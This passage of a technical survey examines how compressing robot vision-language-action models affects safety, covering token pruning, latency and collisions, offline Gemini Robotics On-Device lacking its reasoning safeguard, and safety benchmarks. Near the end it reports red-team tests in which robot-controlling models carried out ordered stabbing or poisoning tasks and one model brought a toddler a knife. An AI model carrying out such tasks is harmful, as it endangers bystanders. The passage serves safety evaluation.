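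Part of the problem is that a few activations are much larger than the rest. Rounding the values (8, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2) to 15 evenly spaced levels between −8 and 8 gives (8, 0, 0, 0), which loses the three small values. Fang and colleagues first apply a Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the values in different combinations, giving (4.25, 4.05, 4.15, 3.55) in this example. Rounding these numbers to 15 levels between −4.25 and 4.25 and reversing the transform gives about (8.2, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which roughly preserves the small values. In the model, a matching change to the weights cancels the transform.

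Their pruning rule also relies less on attention. It keeps a few top-scoring tokens, a ring of tokens around the gripper, and a sample spread as widely as possible over the rest of the image. It calculates the gripper's position from the robot's coordinates. In one test setting, quantization alone lowered CogACT's success rate from 74.8% to 71.8%, and pruning by top scores lowered it further, to 70.9%. Adding the ring raised it to 74.0%, and adding the spread-out sample raised it to 79.3%.

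The table compares the methods on simulated tasks. The tasks for CogACT come from SIMPLER, a simulator built to resemble real robot tests, and the tasks for the other methods come from LIBERO.

| Method | Model | Visual tokens kept | Speed-up | Success, full model | Success, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-Pruner | OpenVLA-OFT | varies by frame | 1.89× (backbone only) | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| ActPrune | OpenVLA-OFT | 25% | 1.61× | 96.5% | 96.1% |
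| ActPrune | π0.5 | 25% | 1.03× | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| SAPrune | OpenVLA-OFT | 12.5% | 1.72× | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| SAPrune | π0.5 | 12.5% | 1.53× | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| SQAP-VLA | CogACT | 60% | 1.93× (with 4-bit rounding) | 74.8% | 79.3% |

These speed-ups were measured on desktop or workstation graphics cards, not robot computers, and are hard to compare between papers. Moon and colleagues attribute the small gain on π0.5 to its action head, which takes the same time however many visual tokens remain. But Shi and colleagues measured a much larger gain on the same model with different hardware and software.

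On real robots, SAFE-Pruner lowered the average success rate of π0.5 from 81.3% to 79.3%, and SAPrune lowered that of π0 from 55.5% to 54.0%. ActPrune caused larger drops, lowering the success rate of π0.5 from 60% to 50% when it kept half the tokens, to 37.5% with a quarter and to 15% with an eighth. Keeping a quarter of the tokens reduced latency by 7% but reduced successes by more than a third. Each of these four rates comes from only 40 trials, so the drop to 50% could be due to chance.

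### A hand at the edge of the image

This example is reasoned from the published rules and is not an experimental result. An arm carries a bowl steadily across a table. The fixed camera's image has 16 by 16 patches and shows a table 80 cm wide, so each patch covers about 5 cm. A person's hand, which was in no earlier frame, enters at a far corner, away from the gripper's path, and covers six patches.

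With DeeR-VLA, DySL-VLA or EdgeNav-QE, all six of the hand's tokens reach the language model, but the policy misses the hand if it skips the layers that would have responded to it. It could detect the hand in the next image, but it will probably skip those layers again if its movements still agree, stay smooth or look certain.

When a hand enters the scene after the key frame, SAFE-Pruner forecasts attention to it by copying from whatever looked most similar in the key frame, perhaps the bare wooden table. The hand's patches therefore probably score low and are pruned. The early layers still process them in every frame, but a small new object may change attention too little to trigger a refresh. Suppose 20 patches near the gripper have an attention of 1 and the other 236 have 0.1. If attention to the hand's six patches triples to 0.3, the cosine similarity between forecast and observed attention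 is still 0.995. The later layers would then process the hand's patches only when they scored high enough to be kept, or when something else triggered a full-frame refresh, such as the robot going from carrying a bowl to putting it down.

ActPrune removes the hand's patches before the encoder runs, except any that are anchors. Moon and colleagues state that later layers cannot recover a removed patch. The hand then contributes only to a coarse token. If that token averages 50 dropped patches from that quarter of the image, the hand accounts for 12% of it. While the gripper is closed around the bowl, ActPrune keeps the hand in detail once it comes within about 17 cm of the plotted path. The wrist camera's view might include the hand in detail sooner, because the rule for that camera favours patches that have changed.

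SAPrune starts every frame with all 256 tokens and makes its first cut after three layers, so other tokens can absorb some information about the hand before any are removed. The first cut always removes the 32 tokens that receive the least attention from the action, including any that show the hand. Hand tokens that rank higher may be kept in the places reserved for unusual tokens, but two later cuts could still remove them.

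SQAP-VLA is the most likely to keep part of the hand. It retains 60% of the tokens and spreads some of them over the image whether or not they seem relevant, so at least one of six neighbouring patches would probably remain.

Even if the model keeps an image token showing a person's hand, that token can influence only the next plan. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight movements from each image. With DySL-VLA on a Jetson Orin, it takes 345 milliseconds per plan, so it produces 23 movements per second from fewer than three new images per second. The full model might also fail to react to the hand if its demonstrations never included people. An experiment would therefore have to run both the full and shortened versions on the same scenes and count how often only the shortened one fails to react.

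### Can pruning improve focus?

Pruning may also help the model by removing irrelevant parts of the image that distract it. Ma and colleagues suggest this to explain why SAFE-Pruner slightly beat the full model in some cases, such as one SIMPLER setting (61.9% against 61.3%). On their real robot, success at throwing a small basketball rose from 77% to 81%, but success at packing a doll fell from 73% to 67%. With 200 trials per model, the rise in the basketball task could be chance.

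SQAP-VLA provides stronger evidence. In the same test setting, the 4-bit CogACT completed 71.8% of tasks with all its tokens and between 76.6% and 79.3% with 30 to 60% of them removed. Both versions had 4-bit weights and activations, so the gain came from choosing which tokens to keep. However, about three quarters of the improvement over the original 16-bit model came from one task, placing an apple in a drawer, where success rose from 50.9% to 64.8%. In the ablation, adding the sample of tokens spread across the scene produced the largest gain, so keeping a view of the whole scene may have helped as much as removing distractions.

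The rule for choosing which tokens to drop matters. Dropping tokens at random cut CogACT's task success to 20.9%, although it had left attack success stable in chat models. A rule that preserves task success can therefore be poor at preserving refusals, and vice versa. Focusing the model on its task also doesn't necessarily improve physical safety, because a bystander's hand is irrelevant to putting an apple in a drawer.

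### What the evaluations leave out

The tests of DySL-VLA, EdgeNav-QE and the pruning methods in the table measure task success, speed, computation and sometimes memory or path length. They do not count collisions, include bystanders or give the robot harmful instructions. Liu and colleagues still conclude from EdgeNav-QE that aggressive compression "need not compromise safety-critical performance", although a run in their test counts as successful even if the robot hits furniture on the way to its target.

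Shi and colleagues came closest to testing unusual conditions. They ran π0.5 on 10,030 of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, and SAPrune lowered success from 85.7% to 84.5%. The alterations do not include a person reaching into the scene. Even if they did, the average success rate would barely reflect failures on rare hazards. If a hazard appeared in one of every thousand runs and the pruned model failed in each of those runs, overall success would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

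Shi and colleagues acknowledge that token pruning "may remove visual evidence needed for reliable control" in rare or unfamiliar situations. They expect particular trouble with unfamiliar objects, heavily occluded objects and fine contact, and they recommend validation, monitoring and safety constraints for each task before deployment.

Pruning could also make a model miss that an instruction is harmful. Most of these pruning rules favour what the model needs for its next movement, but whether a task is dangerous may depend on something else in the scene, such as a child beside the stove. The matched scenes in *HazardArena* could test this directly if researchers also recorded the exit layer and the surviving patches at every step. If a policy stopped at layer 6 as often in front of a power socket as in front of a harmless slot, its exit rule would not be giving the hazard extra computation.

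## Late actions: speed and collisions on embedded computers

A model with truncated perception can fail to detect a hand at the edge of the image, but the arm can also hit that hand when a full model outputs a movement too late, after the arm and the hand have left the positions the camera recorded. This delay gives developers a safety reason to compress a model, because a slightly less accurate movement may be safer than an accurate one that comes most of a second late.

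### How far a machine moves during one inference

A machine moving at speed v covers a distance d = v·L in the time L its model takes to produce an output. The table gives d for four measured latencies. The speeds are assumptions, and the latencies come from computers on a test bench, so the drone column only illustrates the effect of higher speed.

| Model and computer | Latency | Walking robot, 1 m/s | Arm, 0.5 m/s | Drone, 5 m/s |
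|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, optimised, Jetson Thor | 39.9 ms | 4 cm | 2 cm | 20 cm |
| GR00T N1.7, unoptimised, Jetson Thor | 125 ms | 13 cm | 6 cm | 63 cm |
| LiteVLA-Edge, Jetson AGX Orin | 150.5 ms | 15 cm | 8 cm | 75 cm |
| OpenVLA, full, Jetson Thor | 797 ms | 80 cm | 40 cm | 4.0 m |

The delay can be twice as long for something that appears just after the camera takes a frame, because the model has to finish processing that frame before it starts on the next. The walking robot could cover 1.6 metres with the full OpenVLA, or 30 cm with LiteVLA-Edge, before it began to respond to a person stepping out. It would then still have to brake.

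Williams and colleagues built LiteVLA-Edge, a small 4-bit model whose latency hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.13 ms. They call the board an AGX Orin in most places but an Orin NX, which is much weaker, above their results, so a developer should measure the latency again before relying on it. They also argue that the model is fast enough for a robot to correct its path when objects move, but they did not test this.

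The GR00T figures come from Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial for running NVIDIA's humanoid model. Much of the speed-up came from changes other than compression. Changing the inference software while keeping 16-bit numbers cut the time from about 126 to 81 ms. Two further changes brought it to 40 ms. Quantization saved about 13 ms in the vision and language layers, and the action head, which takes four steps to produce a movement, became 28 ms faster, mostly because the new version computes some values once instead of at every step.

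The tutorial reports no measurable loss in task success, but it does not count collisions. On five recorded runs, the average absolute error of the movements rose by 21%, which the tutorial treats as essentially unchanged. Even the unoptimised GR00T discards 12 of the 28 text layers of the VLM it builds on.

### Smaller is not always faster

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLAs in 19 configurations on a Jetson AGX Thor and an AMD computer. Every model received the same tabletop scene and ran without optional speed-ups. On the Jetson, the slowest took 82 times as long as the fastest (6.3 seconds against 77 milliseconds). On logarithmic scales, the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in latency on the Jetson and 15% on the AMD computer.

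Latency depends more on how a model produces its movements. It is roughly

L = F + N·t

where F is the time for preparing and reading the images and the instruction, N is the number of steps that must run one after another to generate the movement, and t is the time per step. VLA-0, with 3.8 billion parameters, writes its movements as decimal numbers. That took 208 tokens at about 30 ms each, or 6.2 seconds. SmolVLA, the smallest model in the test at 0.45 billion parameters, refines noise over ten steps and took 191 ms. SimpleVLA-RL has 17 times as many parameters but outputs all its movements in one pass, and it took 129 ms. Generating the movement was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations.

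Smaller models are more likely to be faster when they work the same way as the larger ones. OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter both use a single pass, and OpenVLA-OFT, with 5.2 times the parameters, took 2.7 times as long. Compressing a model can also speed it up, as pruning did for OpenVLA. But replacing a large single-pass model with a small one that generates tokens one by one could make a robot both slower and less capable.

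The image encoder took 17% of OpenVLA-OFT's time and under 1% of VLA-0's, which limits how much time an early exit from it can save. Visual token pruning can save more in OpenVLA-OFT, because the language model's pass over the image and instruction took 61% of the time. Compressing the model does not speed up image preparation on the CPU, which grew from 12% to 39% of GR00T's time once the rest ran faster.

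Latency also depends on the scene for four configurations, which produce more tokens for some frames than for others. Over 24 frames of one run, their latency varied by 12 to 122%. A developer calculating a stopping distance for such a model needs its longest delay rather than the median.

### Faster software can also change the movements

A developer could try to avoid the risks of compression by speeding up only the software. Xu, Tan and colleagues cut π0.5's latency from 318 to 73 ms by compiling the model and then replacing its inference software. Lower-precision weights saved only another 28 ms.

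But these software changes altered the robot's commands. Two copies of π0.5 compiled separately on the Jetson gave outputs for the same frame that differed by up to 2.0, enough to turn "open the gripper" into "close the gripper". Outputs from repeated calls to one copy differed by at most 0.07. The comparison used 11 frames and did not show whether the robot would have dropped anything.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, found a similar fault that did affect the task. Their software for running VLAs on different chips calculated the positions of SmolVLA's image patches at a slightly different precision from the original, so some patches received the wrong position label. The largest errors were in the gripper command. The robot completed 2 of 10 runs of one simulated task with this fault, and 9 of 10 with the same weights after they matched the original precision.

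### Action chunks and the time between looks

A model that outputs a chunk of movements spreads the time for one slow inference over many movements. LIBERO's controller carries out 20 movements per second, so Xu, Tan and colleagues count a model as fast enough if it needs less than 50 ms per movement. Ten of the 19 configurations met this limit on the Jetson. π0.5 needed 8.1 ms per movement because it produced 50 movements in 405 ms.

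Keeping up in this sense does not mean reacting quickly. Suppose the robot carries out S movements, each lasting Δt, and then waits for the next chunk. Something that appears just after a frame has to wait for the current inference, the whole chunk and another inference, so the longest delay before a reaction is

R = 2L + S·Δt

The last column of the table applies this formula to their measurements, assuming that the robot carries out every movement in the chunk.

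| Model | Parameters | Latency | Movements per chunk | Time per movement | Longest delay before a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL | 7.5 billion | 129 ms | 8 | 16.1 ms | 0.7 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | 250 ms | 8 | 31.3 ms | 0.9 s |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 77 ms | 30 | 2.6 ms | 1.7 s |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 191 ms | 50 | 3.8 ms | 2.9 s |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | 405 ms | 50 | 8.1 ms | 3.3 s |
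| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | 6,293 ms | 8 | 787 ms | 13.0 s |

X-VLA has the lowest latency of all 19 configurations, but OpenVLA-OFT would react sooner because it observes the scene more often. For π0.5, most of the reaction delay comes from the chunk length. Making inference ten times faster would only shorten the delay from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. Carrying out 10 movements per chunk instead of 50 would shorten it to 1.3 seconds.

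Long chunks also delay the correction of small errors. Nguyen and colleagues varied how many movements SmolVLA made before looking again. It completed 49 of 50 simulated runs when it looked every 16 movements, but 19 when it carried out all 50 movements in a chunk before looking again. It completed 41 when it looked after every movement, so looking more often did not always help.

They also added delays of up to 2 seconds before each chunk of actions reached a real two-armed robot. It still completed 9 or 10 of 10 runs at every setting. The robot stood still while it waited and the objects barely moved, so the camera image from before the delay was still accurate. Latency becomes a hazard when something in the scene moves or when the robot keeps moving during inference.

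With asynchronous inference, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. This removes the pauses and shortens the longest delay to about L + S·Δt. But the new chunk starts from where the robot was when the camera took the frame. At a latency of 150 ms, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 7.5 cm before the chunk is ready, so the chunk's first movements may jerk the arm back or send it past the target.

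McLeod (2026), in *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times*, reports on VLASH, a method that deals with this mismatch by predicting the robot's future state. The robot's own motion is fairly predictable because it follows commands the software already has, but a person's motion is not. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 21 cm in the same 150 ms, and correcting for the arm's position doesn't account for that movement.

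### Collisions while the model is thinking

Most simulators pause while the model computes, which hides the effects of a slow answer. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built one that can keep running. A delivery robot crosses a simulated city at 2 m/s among pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles. At each step, a VLM chooses one of 16 actions, such as moving 4 metres, turning or waiting. They tested eight general-purpose VLMs on 36 routes at three levels of crowding.

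Average collisions rose from 24.4 per run on the easy setting to 40.7 on the hard one, while the robot reached its destination in 94.1% of runs on both. The hard routes were repeated with the world paused during inference to isolate the effect of the delay. Collisions fell to 3.3 per run, and the share of runs that finished without any safety violation rose from 0.7% to 19.8%.

The twelvefold increase probably overstates the danger of acting on an old picture. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened during inference, after the robot had finished its last move. The pedestrians follow scripts, so in many of these collisions they probably walked into a stationary robot. Real people would usually go around it. The simulator can also count one long contact several times.

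Collisions during the robot's own movements are better evidence. They rose from 3.3 to 6.4 per run. The robot also made more decisions, so collisions per decision rose by about 50%. The models were told only in the moving world that longer moves increase risk, and they chose shorter moves there.

Xu, Ren and colleagues estimate how long each model leaves the robot exposed by multiplying its average response time by its average number of decisions per run. The table gives this product, with averages over the three levels of crowding.

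| Model | Seconds per decision | Decisions per run | Exposure | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 54.6 | 268 s | 19.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.6 | 51.7 | 341 s | 22.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.9 | 58.9 | 348 s | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4 | 69.1 | 580 s | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.2 | 66.7 | 747 s | 27.7 |
| Inkling | 26.0 | 38.5 | 1,001 s | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.4 | 52.4 | 2,117 s | 51.4 |
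| Grok 4.6 | 40.4 | 60.9 | 2,460 s | 59.5 |

Exposure explains 93.4% of the variation in collisions between models, and response time alone explains 78.4%. Inkling is the main exception. It had 21.9 collisions, while a straight line fitted to the eight models predicts about 31. It favoured long moves and rarely waited, so it needed the fewest decisions. It also had the fewest collisions when the world was paused. The strong overall fit depends on the two slowest models; among the other six, exposure explains only about a fifth of the variation.

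Reducing how much a single model reasons is a closer parallel to compression. With less reasoning on the hard routes, Claude Sonnet 5 answered in 3.5 seconds instead of 5.2. But it needed 81 decisions per run instead of 55, so its exposure hardly changed (282 seconds against 286). Its collisions rose from 20.9 to 38.2, almost entirely because it hit more things while moving. A compressed model that makes worse decisions could lose the benefit of its speed in the same way.

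More reasoning did not improve safety either. At the highest reasoning settings, average collisions across all eight models rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. The robot collided slightly less often while moving, but the longer waits led to many more collisions.

Training can partly make up for a known delay. Xu, Ren and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters in the simulator, with every decision delayed by 3 seconds. On new maps with the same delay, it had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 17.8 for the model without this training. A developer who moved such a model to a faster or slower computer would need to test it again, because the delay would differ from the one used in training.

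### Running the full model off the robot

The models in *RT-SAFE* ran through online services, with delays of 5 to 40 seconds, far longer than those of a VLA on a Jetson. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), nearby servers reached over Wi-Fi 7 cut total latency, including network time, to as little as about a third of that of a Jetson Thor limited to 70 watts. The paper also cites a finding that running the model on board can shorten battery life by up to about 45%.

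A developer with a good connection may be able to run the full model quickly off the robot, without compressing it. Microsoft Research's *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (2026) argues that offloading inference can improve task success. *Offload or Overload* (2026), a Microsoft measurement study of robots that move around and handle objects, found that smaller onboard chips could not run all the software such a robot needs, while larger ones shortened battery life by several hours.

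The same study found that added network delay made robots less accurate, though faster server chips could compensate. Wi-Fi added a few milliseconds of delay on an idle network and tens of milliseconds on a busy one. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels only 5 cm farther during an extra 50 ms of delay.

A broken connection is more dangerous than a slow one. If the connection breaks while a robot is moving at 1 m/s and executing 20 movements per second, the robot travels another 40 cm before it runs out of commands if its chunk has eight movements left, or 2.5 metres if it has 50. If the model sends velocities instead, a simple controller may keep repeating the last one, so the robot needs a timer that stops it when no new command arrives. At 1 m/s, a 200 ms timer would let it travel 20 cm before braking.

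Stopping is not always safe, however. An arm can usually hold its position, but a walking robot may fall if it freezes mid-step. A drone needs an onboard controller that can make it hover or land without the server. If it was flying towards a person, it may also need enough onboard vision to avoid them.

A small onboard model could take over when the connection fails. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis expects the largest developers, such as NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, to run most of the computation in data centres and leave a small model on the robot for low-level control and safety. *Action Deviation-Aware Inference for Low-Latency Wireless Robots* (2025) tested a different split, in which a small model on the device drafts actions and a large model on a server checks them. The Wi-Fi round trip in that test averaged 12 ms, but the average doesn't show how the robot behaves when no reply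 comes.

The switch to the small model may come halfway through a task, so developers would need to test that model by itself and also run tests that cut the connection at difficult moments, such as while an arm is passing a knife to someone.

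## Gemini Robotics On-Device: a robot model separated from its safety reasoning

Gemini Robotics On-Device is a VLA that Google DeepMind built to run entirely on a robot's own computer. The company released the first version in June 2025 and On-Device 2 in July 2026. In the complete Gemini Robotics system, a separate model judges whether a task is harmful, and Google DeepMind offers that model only as an online service. A robot that runs either version of On-Device offline can therefore be less safe than the complete system, even if compression did not degrade the VLA.

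Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, gives two reasons for running the VLA on the robot: some tasks can't tolerate network delay, and some places have a poor network connection or none. The news report *Google DeepMind’s optimized AI model runs directly on robots* adds a third reason, which is that some companies have strict security requirements. Such companies may not want camera images to leave the building. Google DeepMind gives only selected "trusted testers" access to the model. Parada said in 2025 that the company wanted to learn more about how people use the model and how safe it is. Google DeepMind restricts access to On-Device 2 in the same way.

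### Which layers remain on the robot

The complete system uses one model to reason and another to control the robot's movements. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning) is a VLM that takes in video, speech and text. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how it plans the steps of a task and calls a VLA to carry out each one, as a chatbot calls a search engine. The VLA turns each step into movements, and a low-level controller keeps them free of collisions and within force limits. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

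The table shows what a developer has after installing only On-Device 2.

| Layer | Job | Comes with On-Device 2 | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied-reasoning model (ER 2) | Judges the request, asks questions, halts the robot near people | No | No |
| VLA (On-Device 2) | Turns images and an instruction into movements | Yes | Yes |
| Low-level controller | Avoids collisions, limits force, keeps balance | No | Yes |
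| Hardware safety functions, such as an emergency stop | Cut power or hold the robot still | No | Yes |

Industrial arms usually come with a controller and an emergency stop, so the reasoning model is the layer most likely to be missing.

The first version had the same gap. Parada wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind handled semantic safety through its Live API, an online service. Whitwam (2025), in *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, reported that the new model had no cloud component and let robots operate with full autonomy. A robot operating without the cloud therefore lacks the Live API's safety check.

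Even a developer who can reach the reasoning model over a network can't treat it as a certified safeguard. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Google DeepMind also warns that although its earlier 1.5 models can stop when a person approaches, this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

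### One instruction, with and without a connection

In a hypothetical example, a two-armed robot is in a kitchen with a woman and her small daughter when someone says, "Give her the cup." The cup holds hot coffee, and the child is closer. The analysis that follows is inferred from Google DeepMind's descriptions, not from a test.

With a connection, the system should work like this:

1. The robot streams video and sound to ER 2.
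2. ER 2 notices that "her" could mean either person and that the cup is steaming, so it asks who should get the coffee.
3. After hearing the answer, it gives the VLA a narrower instruction, such as "hand the cup to the woman by the sink".
4. The VLA outputs movements, and the controller checks them for collisions and excessive force.
5. If the child walks up to the arm, ER 2 calls a function that stops the robot.

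Without a connection, the original sentence goes straight to On-Device 2. The model outputs only movements, so it can't respond with a question. It may offer the cup to whichever person stands where people stood in its training demonstrations. The controller would not intervene, because a gentle handover stays within force and collision limits. An openly harmful order would also go straight to the model. The model might not carry it out, but neither of its model cards gives a refusal rate.

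The connection could also fail between steps 3 and 5. The VLA would then have a sensible instruction, but ER 2 would no longer be monitoring for the child. The model cards and launch posts don't specify whether the robot should finish the handover, hold still or put the cup down.

### What the model cards report

Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) lists three kinds of risk but contains no safety results. The risks are mistakes and misalignment, bias, and misuse, including new ways to jailbreak robots. The card advises developers to connect the VLA to an embodied-reasoning model and to a low-level controller built for their hardware.

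The card describes the on-device model as similar in skill to the larger Gemini Robotics VLA. In the charts Parada published, the larger model succeeded in about 60 to 75% of generalisation tests, depending on the type of test, and the on-device model in about 52 to 74%. These figures don't measure how likely either model is to attempt something harmful.

The July 2026 card gives similar advice and also recommends hardware-specific safety functions. It reports that Google DeepMind ran safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) on the VLA itself, using specific robots, and tracked collision rates, motion quality and robustness in unfamiliar conditions. Most of the compression studies described earlier omitted such measures. But the card gives no values, so a developer can't tell how often the model collides. It also doesn't name the robots used in these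 safety tests. The evaluation mainly covered stationary two-armed robots, and the card excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control from its scope.

The model outputs actions and no text. Google DeepMind considers this an advantage because it minimises the usual risks of generated content, but it also means the model cannot refuse in words.

Many developers will also change the model after Google DeepMind has tested it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that On-Device 2 typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. With the most training data tested, it reached 53.3% success on one new robot, the SO101, and 75.6% on another, made by Dexmate, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the first version. The adapted robots still failed in roughly a quarter to a half of their attempts, and the pruning experiments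 showed that failures can turn out very differently. A collision rate measured on one robot would be weak evidence about a retrained model on another. Developers can at least try out the model in a physics simulator that Google DeepMind supplies.

On-Device 2 combines Google's small Gemma models with technology from Gemini Robotics 1.5. Neither card gives the model's parameter count, its numerical precision or the computer it needs, and neither states whether Google DeepMind distilled it from a larger VLA. Outsiders therefore can't measure how much compression has reduced safety, if at all, but the documentation is enough to show that the reasoning layer is missing.

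### What the ASIMOV benchmarks ask

Google DeepMind tests semantic safety with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The first came from Sermanet and colleagues' work on robot constitutions. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, replaced it with ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- The injury test contains 319 short texts based on US hospital records. In one, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth, and the proposed action is to alert his grandmother. The model answers multiple-choice questions about the likely injury, its severity, and how the action would change the risk. The score is its accuracy.
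- The video test contains 287 generated clips. The model judges whether an injury is realistic and gives the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it. The timing score is the average error in seconds.
- The constraints test contains 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. The model points to the objects it may handle. Any point inside the box around a forbidden object counts as a violation.

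GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, among the strongest models of September 2025, identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the texts. They were worse at judging actions, where the best accuracy was 74%. On the constraints test, the violation rates of the models compared ranged from 38.6% to 75%.

A model that points only at the bare table never violates a rule, so a low violation rate can hide a loss of competence. Jindal and colleagues checked for this when they trained an earlier ER model to follow such rules. They first used 200 examples in which the model listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and only then pointed. They then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty for violations. The trained model had the lowest violation rate in their comparison, and its pointing accuracy did not change significantly. Its written reasoning also became half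 as long, which would shorten a robot's wait for the answer.

ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026, tests a reasoning model that can use a VLA. Parada describes three abilities: to "refuse unsafe tool calls from a VLA", to predict whether a task is possible, and to ask a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add a fourth, monitoring the surroundings. The refusal test probably measures whether the reasoning model declines to start an unsafe movement, because in Hansen and Xu's account the reasoning model calls the VLA. The quoted phrase could also mean that the VLA issues the calls, which is how The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* explains it.

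Hansen and Xu report, with a chart of the scores, that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They also report that it stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Their post and the ER 2 model card give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety technical report.

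Hansen and Xu report that when ER 2 had to find the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 48 cm in that time. A stop command with that much error would come too late to protect a hand already beside the arm, so the robot also needs a faster safeguard.

### Whether the on-device model can take these tests

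On-Device 2 can't be evaluated on either test by itself because it outputs motor commands. ASIMOV-2.0 requires multiple-choice answers, times or points on an image, and ASIMOV-Agentic requires a model that can call tools and consult a person. Li and colleagues describe ASIMOV as a basis for comparing VLAs, but it can compare only VLAs that also produce answers of this kind, or systems that include a reasoning model.

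Parada recommended in 2025 that developers run the semantic safety benchmark on the end-to-end system. This makes sense for a connected robot, but the score would mostly reflect the online model, which the robot loses when its connection fails.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, also argue that a benchmark result for a model can't justify deploying a particular robot. They want separate approval of the model, the integrated system, and each robot's task at each site. They work for a company that is developing certification schemes for the last two, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They also overextend the ASIMOV evidence by citing violation rates above 30% to show that leading models would mishandle a care-home resident's request for insulin, when those rates come from pointing at objects in pictures.

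For an action-only model, the test has to be physical, with real or simulated objects and a record of what the robot does to them. The matched scenes in *HazardArena* work this way, as does the RoboHarm benchmark, in which three models controlling real two-armed robots were ordered to carry out five hazardous tasks. One model, MolmoAct2, was a VLA, and the other two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are general-purpose models that can refuse in words. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, each model attempted each task 20 times, so the model refused that one task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals.

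RoboHarm therefore also casts doubt on the safety reasoning that On-Device 2 lacks, since a model that can reason and refuse may still carry out a harmful task. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) found a similar gap in five Claude models, which were nearly always safe in written hypothetical situations. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this rate does not show how often such failures would happen in everyday use. It is still a reason to distrust written safety scores as a measure of what a model will do when it controls a robot.

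### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the offline robot

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA so far in November 2026 and listed safety among its improvements. The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of resistance to manipulation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is a general-purpose model, and it does not protect a robot running On-Device 2 offline.

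A developer could fill the gap by running a small VLM on the robot to judge instructions. Jindal and colleagues consider smaller models suitable for this role but found that they generally scored lower than large ones. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury and 19% less accurate at recognising severe risks. The even smaller GPT-5 nano was 5% and 17% less accurate than GPT-5 on the same tasks, so size alone doesn't determine the loss of accuracy. Longer reasoning helped the small models most, but the robot would have to stand still while the model generated its reasoning.

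A 4-bit judge with 4 billion parameters also needs at least 2 GB of memory. That is too much to fit beside a 4-bit OpenVLA on the 8 GB Jetson Orin NX, but both could fit on the 16 GB version.

A simpler option is to let the offline robot accept only tasks that a person has reviewed, such as moving parts between two bins. This would block "give her the cup", but it wouldn't help if someone had left a lit blowtorch in one of the bins.

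## Tesla FSD v14 Lite: a driving model distilled for an older computer

FSD v14 Lite is a compressed version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla while the driver watches the road. Tesla distilled it from the software in its newer cars so it would run on Hardware 3, the computer in most Teslas built between 2019 and 2023. Tesla has released it to ordinary car owners, whereas Google DeepMind gives On-Device 2 only to selected testers.

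Tesla does not publish the architecture of either model. Release notes for the full version, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), mention a vision encoder and a reinforcement-learning stage, but many kinds of driving model have both. So v14 Lite is a distilled camera-to-action model in mass use, but it has not been documented as a VLA. The reported problems all concern physical safety.

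### From the promise to the Lite version

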